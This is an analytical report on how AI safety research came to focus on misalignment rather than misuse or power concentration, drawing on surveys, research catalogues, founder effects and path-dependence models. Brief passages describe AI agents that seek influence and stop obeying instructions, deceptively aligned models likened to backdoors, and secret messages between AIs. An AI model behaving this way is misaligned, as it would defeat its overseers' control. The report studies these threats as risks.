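# Why AI safety came to focus on misalignment: deliberate choice, founder effects and path dependence

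## The emphasis on misalignment and how far it goes

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Many of its members worry most about catastrophes that would kill millions of people or permanently end humanity's control over its future. They have given much of their effort to misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and less to the risk that people deliberately use AI to do harm or seize power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) described discussion of AI's existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, as "largely focused" on alignment.

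An emphasis like this can develop because people weigh the dangers and conclude that misalignment is the worst, or the one where work helps most. It can also develop because a field's first members happen to care about one danger and then hire, fund and train others who care about it too.

If the field chose to emphasize misalignment after comparing it with other dangers, critics have arguments to answer. If the emphasis is an accident, other dangers may have fewer people and less money than a fair comparison would give them, and the field may have no habit of checking for this. Either origin could have led to the right priority or the wrong one.

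### Threat models and actors

A threat model is an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, including who or what acts, the steps involved and the result. Debates about the field's priorities mostly concern misalignment, misuse and power concentration.

**Misalignment.** Suppose companies train AI agents to run large parts of their business, and the training rewards whatever raises measured performance. Agents that gather money, access and influence score well, so training reinforces this behavior even though nobody asked for it. Once the agents are capable enough and the economy depends on them, they stop following instructions, and people cannot regain control.

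**Misuse** is the risk that people deliberately use AI to do great harm, with the system doing what they ask. For example, a terrorist group with little training in biology might use an AI system to get through the difficult steps of making a pathogen, and then release the pathogen.

**Power concentration** is the risk that a small group uses AI to gain lasting and unaccountable control over a country or the world. For example, a head of government could replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Repression used to need the cooperation of many people who could refuse, but he would no longer need them and could cancel the next election.

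Authors define these categories differently, so figures for the same category do not always refer to the same danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk, for example, counts reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as misuse, alongside intentional harm.

Four organizations and communities recur in the history of the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, works on the dangers of AI systems more intelligent than people. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, studied threats to humanity's survival. LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky started in 2009, hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good, supplied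 much of the field's early staff and money. In this report, "the founding network" means the people and organizations that were connected to one another through these four before 2015.

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, became the field's largest private funder in the mid-2010s. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build advanced AI systems and employ many of the researchers who study the risks.

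### What safety researchers believed in 2020

If researchers thought misuse was as likely as misalignment but still worked mostly on misalignment, something other than their own assessment would have to explain that focus. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) provides the evidence that comes closest to testing this. The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, at organizations including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. Respondents were to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause, with a sixth option for any other cause.

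| Scenario | What happens | Threat model |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world | Misalignment |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Many AIs, which training has accidentally taught to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Misalignment |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Misalignment |
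| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which ends in catastrophe | Deliberate human action |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI, outside a war of that kind | Misuse |

"Superintelligence" is a 2014 book by Bostrom, and "What failure looks like" is a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

The median probabilities for the five scenarios all lay between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. Three of the five scenarios are forms of misalignment, and the median respondent gave those three a total of 50%, several times the median for misuse. (Medians do not add up: the three separate medians sum to 37.5% at most.) Looking at the three separately makes misuse and war seem about as likely as misalignment, which suggests a gap between what respondents believed and what most of the field worked on.

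That is much less lopsided than discussion in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett observed that most of the community's discussion of existential risk from AI concerned powerful misaligned systems, while the median respondent assigned half of the probability to other scenarios. The mismatch was sharper within misalignment. The "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the other misalignment scenarios, yet respondents thought it no more likely than the others, and 69% of them had lowered their estimate of it since their first year in the field. These findings don't show how the field should have divided its effort, because that also depends on how far work on each danger reduces it and how many people already do that work.

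Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents put at least three scenarios at 10% or below. The middle half of the answers on "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2, on a scale where 0 meant random answers and 6 meant the certainty one has about a fair die. With views this varied and tentative, the field could have defended quite different allocations of effort.

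The survey's list of scenarios already reflects some of the emphasis on misalignment that the survey might be used to measure. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose the five scenarios because they were the most prominent in earlier discussion, so three covered misalignment and one covered misuse. Respondents may well have assigned more probability to misalignment across three options than they would have to a single option. Power concentration had no option of its own, so respondents who feared it had to enter it under misuse or "other scenarios". Most of the other scenarios that respondents described in comments had no public write-up.

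The wording was also faulty. One respondent recalled being unsure whether to include a catastrophe that AI did not cause but that an aligned AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war. The researchers conceded that the instructions should have settled this and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

The survey describes a small field more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Later surveys put related questions to different groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts in general on how convincing they found various threat models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks by their likely severity over five years. The five rated most severe included power centralization as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They also included "dangerous capabilities",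 which bear on both misalignment and misuse, but not AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

The MIT panel is a poor substitute for a repeat of the 2020 survey. It included risk managers from banks and other large companies, and it counted $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe. Its term "power centralization" also covers an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is much milder than the end of elections. AI researchers at large rank their worries in yet another order. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that 3% worried most about out-of-control AI and 11% about malicious use.

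### How effort divides today

Inventories of the field usually sort work by method or organization, so the split by threat model has to be estimated indirectly. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), produced with funding from Coefficient Giving, is among the broadest, with some 800 links. Its online edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, lists papers on evaluations, which test what an AI system can or tends to do. Thirteen test whether systems can carry out long tasks on their own, eleven test whether models understand their own internal states and situation, and six test for dangerous knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. Tests of autonomy and self-awareness matter most to people who fear that a system will escape control, and tests of weapons knowledge matter most to people who fear misuse. By this rough measure, evaluation papers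 relevant to loss of control outnumber those relevant to misuse by four to one.

The Google DeepMind research that Arb Research lists also leans toward misalignment. Judging by their titles, one of the 14 publications is directly about misuse (an evaluation of cybersecurity threats from advanced AI), and another covers jailbreaks (tricks users try to get around a model's safeguards) and models' tendency to flatter. Most of the rest are about deception, monitoring a model's reasoning, or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

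These figures are seriously flawed as a measure of emphasis. Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work to prevent "large unintended negative effects" and openly excludes misuse and policy, so its catalogue would show a field focused on misalignment whatever the field's actual emphasis. The six papers on weapons are therefore a minimum count of work on misuse, and the four-to-one ratio holds only within the catalogue. Paper counts also don't reflect the size of projects, and Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry.

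Staff figures do not show how much safety work is about misalignment either. Arb Research puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, but does not divide those teams by the danger they work on. Michael Dickens's survey of the field for the research organization Rethink Priorities reviewed 34 areas of work and identified 77 organizations. The main criticism in its summary is that the field does too little policy advocacy and public communication. But the summary justifies the survey on the grounds that transformative AI may be a decade or less away and that "misalignment could be catastrophic", and it mentions no other danger there. That is weak evidence about how money is divided, but fairly good evidence that people in the field treat misalignment as the default reason for their work.

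The published counts can't give reliable percentages, so the best supported description is qualitative. Misalignment is the most prominent concern in the field's technical research and in how people in the field describe its purpose. There is some work on misuse, much of it outside the catalogues, and power concentration has had the least attention of the three.

### Why the work is hard to count

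Better bookkeeping would not remove the difficulty, because much technical work serves several threat models at once. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk intended as a provocation and based on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that people use AI systems as tools today, but as the systems become agents, a person who wants to misuse one will just tell it to pursue a harmful goal. From then on, the situation will look much like one in which the AI chose that goal itself.

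Ngo compared the technical problems in pairs. Monitoring an AI for bad behaviour needs much of the same infrastructure as monitoring its users. Detecting a deceptively aligned AI, which behaves well until it sees reason to stop, is nearly the same problem as detecting a backdoor planted by an attacker, because in both cases a rare input radically changes the model's behaviour. Secret messages between AIs resemble jailbreaks because both are inputs that lead a model to do something it should refuse.

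Ngo argued that, for policy, who the actor is matters more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. Someone who fears that terrorists will build bioweapons may want to restrict open-source AI, while someone who fears that states will build them may want more of it, because states will have the AI anyway and open models help the defence. He suggested the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, whoever leads it.

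Arb Research's own catalogue supports his point in places. Its entry for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, lists as targets both knowledge of virology and hacking, which a malicious user might exploit, and knowledge of the model's own safety controls, which a misaligned model might exploit. Researchers who work on unlearning could therefore be counted under either misuse or misalignment.

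The overlap is limited, though, especially for power concentration. Research that makes an AI system reliably obey its owner reduces misalignment, but it does nothing to restrain an owner who wants to rule without elections, and may make that owner more powerful. Laws that divide command of military AI among several people address that danger but offer little protection against a system that ignores commands. An emphasis on misalignment therefore also covers a good part of misuse, but much less of power concentration.

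The field's name causes a separate problem, because people can define "AI safety" in one way and use it in another. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a "Safety Conception", on which AI safety is any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many researchers would give this definition if asked, but in practice, they argue, researchers and organizations often follow a "Catastrophic Conception", on which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. They cite the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, whose main stated reason for existing is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilization has faced. Under this conception, research on bias, privacy, misinformation and the private concentration of power counts as marginal or as part of another field.

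They hold that a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, which projects funders consider and which experts politicians invite. If so, the label not only distorts the count but also affects what people work on. A student who wants to work on AI safety will tend to work on misalignment if that is what the field means by the term.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish catastrophic from everyday harms, and even a strict Catastrophic Conception would include bioterrorism. The narrowing towards misalignment shows more clearly in the word "unintended", which they pass over. As examples of the broad Safety Conception, they quote a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues and a definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Both refer to "unintended" behaviour, just as Arb Research refers to unintended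 effects. A terrorist who gets a working recipe from a chatbot intends the result, so such definitions exclude misuse and make it true by definition that AI safety concentrates on misalignment. An informative claim about that focus has to consider everyone who works on catastrophic risk from AI, whatever they call their work.

### Critics and defenders inside the field

Some of the people best placed to judge think the emphasis is too strong. In June 2020, Andrew Critch, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and David Krueger of the Montreal institute Mila published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long survey of technical research that might help humanity survive AI. They sorted 29 research directions by how many people and how many AI systems each involves, but declined to rank them. Twelve of the directions deal with one person and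 one system. ARCHES lists faulty machines as a source of risk, but also social conditions, such as development races and the slow enfeeblement of people who leave too much to AI.

Critch (2020) then published his own ranking, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He used alignment in its usual technical sense of getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. He said about half of his reason for writing was the worry that progress on this problem is not enough for a world with many people, institutions and AI systems. In his view, researchers who built AI capabilities had regarded them as a stepping stone to safe applications and had thought too little about society, and alignment researchers now regarded one-to-one alignment in the same way.

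Critch scored existing research areas from 1 to 10 for how much they help prevent an existential catastrophe, and called the scores entirely subjective. Preference learning, which means inferring what a person wants, got 1. Computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, got 7, and research on accountability got 8. He reasoned that governments can demand only what looks technically feasible, so computer scientists help most when they solve in advance the problems that future regulation will pose. But interpretability, a central part of alignment research, also scored 8, so even by his own scores the criticism does not apply to a good part of the field's work. He feared what happens to a society of many AI systems even if each one serves its user, so he was not asking the field to shift its focus to misuse.

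Four years later, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the effective altruism career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, made a complaint closer to the present question. His *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) summarizes more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers. Todd found it plausible that the community was "somewhat too focused" on misalignment compared with misuse or concentration of power, and he saw very little work on problems that would remain even if AI were aligned. His wording is cautious, and his sources are anonymous. He also gave a reason for the imbalance that doesn't imply a mistake: most projects on those remaining problems were at too early a stage to take on many people.

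Some readers of his overview defended the existing priorities. One thought most attempts to counter the concentration of power would probably do net harm by spreading dangerous technology that nobody can yet defend against. Another could not see how the danger would arise, because it would require a superintelligence that humans control. A third answered that one can imagine a very advanced chatbot that gives excellent advice on how to become a world leader but never acts by itself. The reply was that anything able to give such advice would already be a superintelligence, and so extremely hard to control.

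These remarks come from a comment thread and none is fully argued, but they show that the disagreement depends on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, a would-be dictator who builds a superintelligence will lose control of it like anyone else, so misalignment should come first. If companies can solve alignment in the ordinary course of business, the main danger comes from the people who control the aligned systems. The case for putting misalignment first is weaker when the concern is misuse, because a system well short of superintelligence, and fully under its user's control, could help a terrorist group build a weapon.

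## What founder effects and path dependence are, and how to test for them

The most useful concepts for studying how AI safety came to emphasize misalignment come from population genetics, sociology and economics. How hard alignment turns out to be matters a great deal for whether that emphasis is right, but it can't settle how the emphasis arose.

### Founder effects

In population genetics, a founder effect is the loss of genetic variation that occurs when very few individuals from a larger population start a new one. The biologist Ernst Mayr gave the first full account of it in 1942. Suppose half the birds on a mainland are red and half are blue, and four birds, chosen at random, reach an island. There is a 62.5% chance that the four are unevenly split between red and blue. The island's later birds descend from them, so the imbalance can last for generations even if neither colour helps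 birds survive.

In a field of research, a founder effect occurs when the first members' particular concerns have a lasting influence on what the field does. People can change their minds, and newcomers can bring concerns of their own, so the effect needs some means of transmission other than biological inheritance, such as founders hiring through their acquaintances.

In 1965, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe described a similar effect in organizations, which later researchers called imprinting. Organizations of a given type tend to keep features from the period when that type first appeared, long after conditions have changed. Stinchcombe suggested that traditions and vested interests may protect the old form, that it may have no better competitor, or that it may still work best. In the last case, its survival isn't evidence of inertia.

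Railways are a clear example of a founder's habit that lasted. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle whose rails lay 4 feet 8½ inches apart. According to the economic historian Puffert in *Path Dependence*, Stephenson kept that width when he built the first modern railways and did not look for the best one. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's width, although most engineers have favoured a broader one.

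### How an early lead can last

Path dependence explains how a habit can persist after the reasons for it are gone. A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of early events, because each step makes further steps in the same direction more likely. Lock-in occurs when changing direction is so hard that people stay on course even where they would now choose another. A founder effect comes from who was there at the beginning, whereas path dependence can produce a lopsided field even from balanced beginnings if a few early events happen to go the same way.

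The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the standard layout to an inventor's attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to stop an early machine's type bars from jamming. Other designs soon avoided the jamming, and the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

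David's explanation begins with touch typing, which teachers first developed for QWERTY machines. A typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists already knew its layout, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, which gave the next typist more reason to learn QWERTY. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

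The economist W. Brian Arthur put the idea into general form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which models a choice between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. In one version, which Puffert reproduces, technique A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 19 to someone who adopts it after 90 others. Technique B is worth 4 at first but 31 after 90 adoptions. Each newcomer compares what the two techniques offer at that moment and chooses A, so B never gets the adopters who would make it better. Arthur had already noted in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that the overall result can be inefficient even when every choice is rational. A student choosing between a research area with supervisors, datasets and funders and one without them is in a similar position.

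The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed both the keyboard story and the theory. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the claims of Dvorak's dramatic superiority rested on dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert objects that they never addressed David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but gave no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered. The keyboard is therefore fair evidence that an early lead can settle a standard, although it is poor evidence that the winning standard was a bad one.

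Liebowitz and Margolis's own favourite case is the video recorder. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* points out that Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before the rival VHS format went on sale there in 1977. VHS overtook Betamax within months despite Sony's early lead, because buyers could see that VHS tapes recorded for longer, and that mattered to them.

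More generally, they argue that a market will rarely stay with a worse technique when somebody knows of a better one, because that person can profit from it. For example, the owner of technique B could sell it below cost to the first adopters and raise the price later. This argument is weaker for research funded by charity. Nobody owns a research topic, so nobody earns a profit by paying people to enter a neglected one. A foundation could pay them anyway, but only if its staff recognize that the topic is neglected and are willing to fund people who have produced little so far.

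### A model with coloured balls

David compared the spread of keyboards to drawing balls from an urn. The simplest version of that model, the Pólya urn, shows how much a small group of founders can matter. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If red balls represent researchers who work on misalignment and blue balls represent researchers who work on other dangers, each draw adds a newcomer who copies a randomly chosen member of the field.

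The share of red balls settles down in every run, but at a different level each time. If a run starts with one red ball and one blue, the long-run share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 70% with probability 0.30. If it starts with three red and one blue, the long-run share *x* has the probability density 3*x*², and it exceeds 70% with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The two extra red balls more than double the chance that red's share exceeds 70%, but blue still ends up with the majority in one run out of eight.

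Early draws matter far more than later ones. If the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, the first draw determines whether the expected long-run share of red is two thirds or one third. Once the urn holds 100 balls, the colour of the next draw makes a difference of only about one percentage point to that expected share.

The simple urn almost always keeps a mixture of colours. In the version that David applied to keyboards, popularity brings a stronger advantage, which grows without limit. One colour's share is then certain to approach 100%, though nobody can predict which colour it will be.

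To model deliberate choice, suppose that each newcomer ignores the current mixture, compares the dangers and picks red with a probability of 60%, because that is the share the evidence supports. The share of red then approaches 60% whatever the urn held at first. Real fields probably fall between the two processes, with some newcomers judging for themselves and others following the people already there. The table compares two fields after each has grown to 400 members. One starts with three red and one blue, and the other with one red and three blue, so their red shares are initially 50 percentage points apart.

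| Newcomers who judge for themselves | Expected difference in red share at 400 members |
|---|---|
| None | 50 points |
| One in ten | 32 points |
| Half | 5 points |
| All | 0.5 points |

If one newcomer in ten judged independently, the two fields would eventually become alike, but nearly two thirds of the founders' influence would remain after a hundredfold growth. If half of the newcomers did, hardly any would remain. We therefore need to know how many people in AI safety weighed the dangers carefully, not just that some did, and how much the rest relied on the choices of earlier members.

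The model also assumes that the newcomers who judge for themselves do so independently. If they learned how to compare dangers from the founders, their 60% would be partly a founder effect.

### What happens to a science when a leading figure dies

Urn models leave out the arguments scientists have about what to study, so measurements from a real science are useful. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compares 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been publishing with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

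After a scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Most of the additional authors came from other subfields. They drew on more recent work and on ideas from outside the subfield. The number of papers in the most cited 1% rose by about 38%.

In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 eminent scientists sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Their control of money or journals therefore doesn't explain why outsiders had stayed away. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Consistent with this, papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by about 13% after the death of a scientist in the more cited half, and by about 4%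 after the death of one in the less cited half. Surviving colleagues also seem to have kept outsiders away. There was no detectable rise where many of the scientist's collaborators sat on grant panels, although this correlation may have other causes.

A founder can therefore influence who joins a field without turning anyone away. But after the eminent scientists died, newcomers to these subfields mostly brought new ideas to the same mainstream questions, while the debate about AI safety is about which questions people work on. The scientists' influence also weakened after their deaths, which counts against lock-in in most of these subfields. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences that are organized differently. Biomedical research consists of many small, nearly separate subfields with outsiders close by, whereas early AI safety had few neighbouring fields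 from which outsiders could come.

### Accidental origins and unjustified priorities

If we could rerun the history of AI safety a hundred times, each time with a different first donor, we could see whether the emphasis on misalignment depended on who that donor was. One donor might have fled a dictatorship and want to keep AI out of the hands of autocrats. Another might have spent a career trying to prevent the use of biological weapons, and a third might have read a frightening book about machines that escape control. If misalignment became the main concern in nearly every run, the emphasis did not depend on the first donor. If the main concern usually followed the donor's, the emphasis had an accidental origin.

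Neither result would show whether the priority is justified. If the main concern depends on the donor, the field may still have picked the worst danger by luck in the runs that end with misalignment. If every run ends with misalignment, that might only be because the technically trained people who join such fields like that kind of problem, however large the danger is.

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is true or false merely from how people came to hold it. ("Genetic" here refers to origins, not genes.) The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists had good reason to accept the ring despite its origin, because it explained what they observed in experiments. Similarly, showing that a donor's taste started the work on misalignment would not answer any of the arguments that misalignment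 is dangerous.

The origin of a belief affects how much weight its popularity deserves. Agreement among a thousand researchers would be strong evidence if they had each examined the dangers separately, but it would add little to their teachers' opinion if they had all learned the conclusion from the same few people and never checked it. An outsider who relies on the consensus therefore has good reason to ask where it came from, while an outsider who can assess the arguments has less need to.

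An accidental origin can also lead to a worse outcome without anyone having made a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which apply to research priorities as follows:

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. Early events steered people towards misalignment, but another focus would have been no better.
- Second-degree path dependence leads to regret. Another focus would have prevented more harm, but nobody could have known this when the choice was made, or changing now would cost more than it would gain.
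- Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. People knew, or could have found out, that another focus was better, and they could have changed at an acceptable cost but did not.

Only third-degree path dependence would amount to a mistake by the field. A choice that was reasonable in 2005 can become a mistake later if new evidence against it arrives and people carry on as before, even though change is practical. Whether change is practical also depends on who bears the losses. A researcher who leaves a familiar topic may lose years of training and a good chance of a job, while the benefit goes to everyone. Each researcher can then have good personal reasons to stay, even though society would gain if many moved together.

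David rejected this scheme in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), calling it of limited use for studying history and misleading as a guide to policy. He also argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. The same caution applies here, because people can compare dangers deliberately, free of any founder's influence, and still get the answer wrong. The three degrees are still useful for deciding whether anyone in AI safety made an avoidable mistake, because applying them means asking what people knew and what they could have done about it.

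### Five tests

Nobody can rerun the field's history, and its present state is weak evidence of how it began. Even when the urn starts balanced, the share of red ends above 75% in a quarter of runs. The tests below depend on finding comparisons that can partly substitute for reruns.

The four explanations compared here are deliberate prioritization, founder effects, lock-in and legibility. Founder effects and lock-in are defined above. Deliberate prioritization means choosing what to work on by comparing the options on stated criteria, so that a different assessment would have led to a different choice. Legibility means how easily a grantmaker can tell what a project will do and whether it succeeded. Several of these explanations may be true at once. For example, a founder's concern might start a field, and a careful comparison might later confirm that the concern deserved priority.

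| Test | Deliberate prioritization | Founder effect | Lock-in | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders reach the same priority? | Yes, if they have similar evidence and values | No, they spread across other dangers | No, unless they have made similar commitments | Yes, if their funders need similar proof of progress |
| Do organizations with different founders differ? | Little, apart from a division of labour | Yes, and for a long time | Yes, according to what each one first invested in | Little, if they seek money from the same funders |
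| Did the founders' other worries also last? | Only those that survived scrutiny | Yes, most of them | Those with jobs and institutions attached | Those that produced projects funders could judge |
| Do priorities move with evidence? | Yes, soon after it appears | Less than the evidence warrants | Hardly, even when opinions change | When a danger becomes easier to study |
| Does effort match stated beliefs? | Yes, after allowing for where work helps most | Yes | No, effort lags behind beliefs | No, where a danger is hard to study |

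One test for founder effects is whether people outside the founding network also put misalignment first. The most informative outsiders worry about catastrophes, know the technology and came to the subject without the network's help. If they also put misalignment first, the founders' tastes are a poor explanation for that priority. Someone who reached that view by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* isn't independent evidence, even if they have no other connection to the network. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because an outsider may accept every factual claim about misalignment and still care more about harms to people alive today.

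**Organizations with different founders.** Under a founder effect, organizations keep their own founders' concerns even when they all have the same evidence. But they may also keep different concerns because they are dividing the work. An organization founded to prevent biological attacks may stay with that task because others already cover misalignment. Its staff would then say that misalignment is important but less neglected. A founder effect is more plausible if they call misalignment a minor danger, because they and the organizations working on misalignment have then drawn different conclusions from the same evidence.

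**The founders' other worries.** Founders bring a whole set of opinions to a field. Later members should have kept most of these opinions if they simply inherited them, but dropped the weaker ones if they examined them. A worry that the field dropped is therefore more informative than one it kept, because a well-founded worry would have lasted in either case.

**Response to evidence.** If people set priorities deliberately, a different assessment would have led them to a different choice, so the most direct test is to check whether priorities changed when assessments did. Periods without important new evidence can't be used for this test, because priorities would stay the same whether or not people were willing to change them. A shift in priorities can also have several explanations. Work on a danger may grow after a striking experiment because people now think the danger is larger, because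 the experiment gave them something to measure, or because a new donor arrived in the same year. Dated documents that give reasons for a decision can help distinguish between these explanations.

**Effort and beliefs.** If people say that one danger is worse but work on another, lock-in or legibility may explain the mismatch, but it may also be that work on the less likely danger helps more. A close match could come from either deliberate prioritization or a founder effect, because founders can pass on their beliefs along with their research topics. The 2020 survey of safety researchers is therefore better evidence about lock-in than about founder effects.

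A result favours one explanation over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that independent outsiders would agree with the field 60% of the time if its priority came from deliberate comparison and 20% of the time if it came from the founders. Agreement would then triple the odds in favour of deliberate comparison. If the field's effort would match its beliefs 70% of the time under both explanations, a match would not change the odds.

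Multiplying such factors across all five tests works only if the results are independent. If one widely read book persuaded both the outsiders and the founders of a new organization, their agreement with the field is one piece of evidence, even though it looks like success on two tests.

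## The concerns of the first organizations and donors

MIRI, the oldest organization in the founding network, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and at first tried to speed up the development of advanced AI. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* reports that MIRI turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, after its staff realized that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might harm humanity or wipe it out. The change was probably more gradual, because Yudkowsky had already published a long text on how to design a "Friendly AI" in 2001.

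Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether superintelligence would be good for people, and the institute stopped trying to speed AI up, so it did not simply inherit its founder's first opinions. Deliberate prioritization requires this kind of response to argument. But Yudkowsky was still thinking about a machine that becomes much more intelligent than its makers, and anyone who thinks about such a machine will soon ask what goals it would have. Someone who came to AI from the study of terrorism or dictatorship would more likely have asked who would own it.

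Campos and Schiff trace the subject to transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to make people more than human. Bostrom belonged to it too, and he and members of the institute talked on its mailing lists for more than a decade. Campos and Schiff attribute two further beliefs to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute: that aligning a very capable AI is an extremely hard technical problem, and that AI progress will at some point accelerate sharply. Both beliefs are reasons to put misalignment first, because if alignment is hard and a system quickly surpasses people, nobody can correct its goals by trial and error.

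### Bostrom's list of dangers

The early transhumanists worried about much more than AI. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified the ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential. He ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability, though he offered the order as a basis for discussion and not as a firm claim. His first five were:

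1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we unknowingly live
4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered virus or other biological agent

Bostrom used "nanotechnology" to mean the ability to build machines molecule by molecule, including bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. A malicious person who released such robots might destroy all life on Earth, and Bostrom thought the robots would be much easier to build than a defence against them. He thought the virus might come from a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic". Two of his first five dangers were therefore clearly misuse, and a third, nuclear war, could also be deliberate.

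Bostrom placed *accidents* with nanotechnology only sixth, because careful engineers could prevent them, for example by making the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. He thought an accident with AI would be harder to stop, because a superintelligence with a mistaken goal would have an enormous intellectual advantage over the people trying to stop it. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. Bostrom put the accident first for AI because of this specific belief about what an intelligent machine could do, not because he generally preferred stories about accidents to stories about villains.

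He also described power concentration, listing a repressive world government among the outcomes in which humanity or its successors survive but waste most of their potential. A small group might form such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. He thought outcomes of this general kind had substantial probability. So by 2002, one of the field's founders had described versions of misalignment, misuse and power concentration. Any account of the field's later emphasis has to explain why misalignment drew so much more work than the other two.

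### What happened to nanotechnology

Bostrom was not alone in fearing nanotechnology. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks and asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the medians, the most relevant of which are these:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
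|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants in the survey rated nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI as the likeliest causes of extinction, with equal medians, but thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely to cause smaller disasters. AI is the only cause in the survey for which the median is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. Participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. People who care above all about extinction therefore had a reason to pay more attention to AI than its death toll alone would justify, but by these estimates they had just as much reason to worry about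 nanotechnology.

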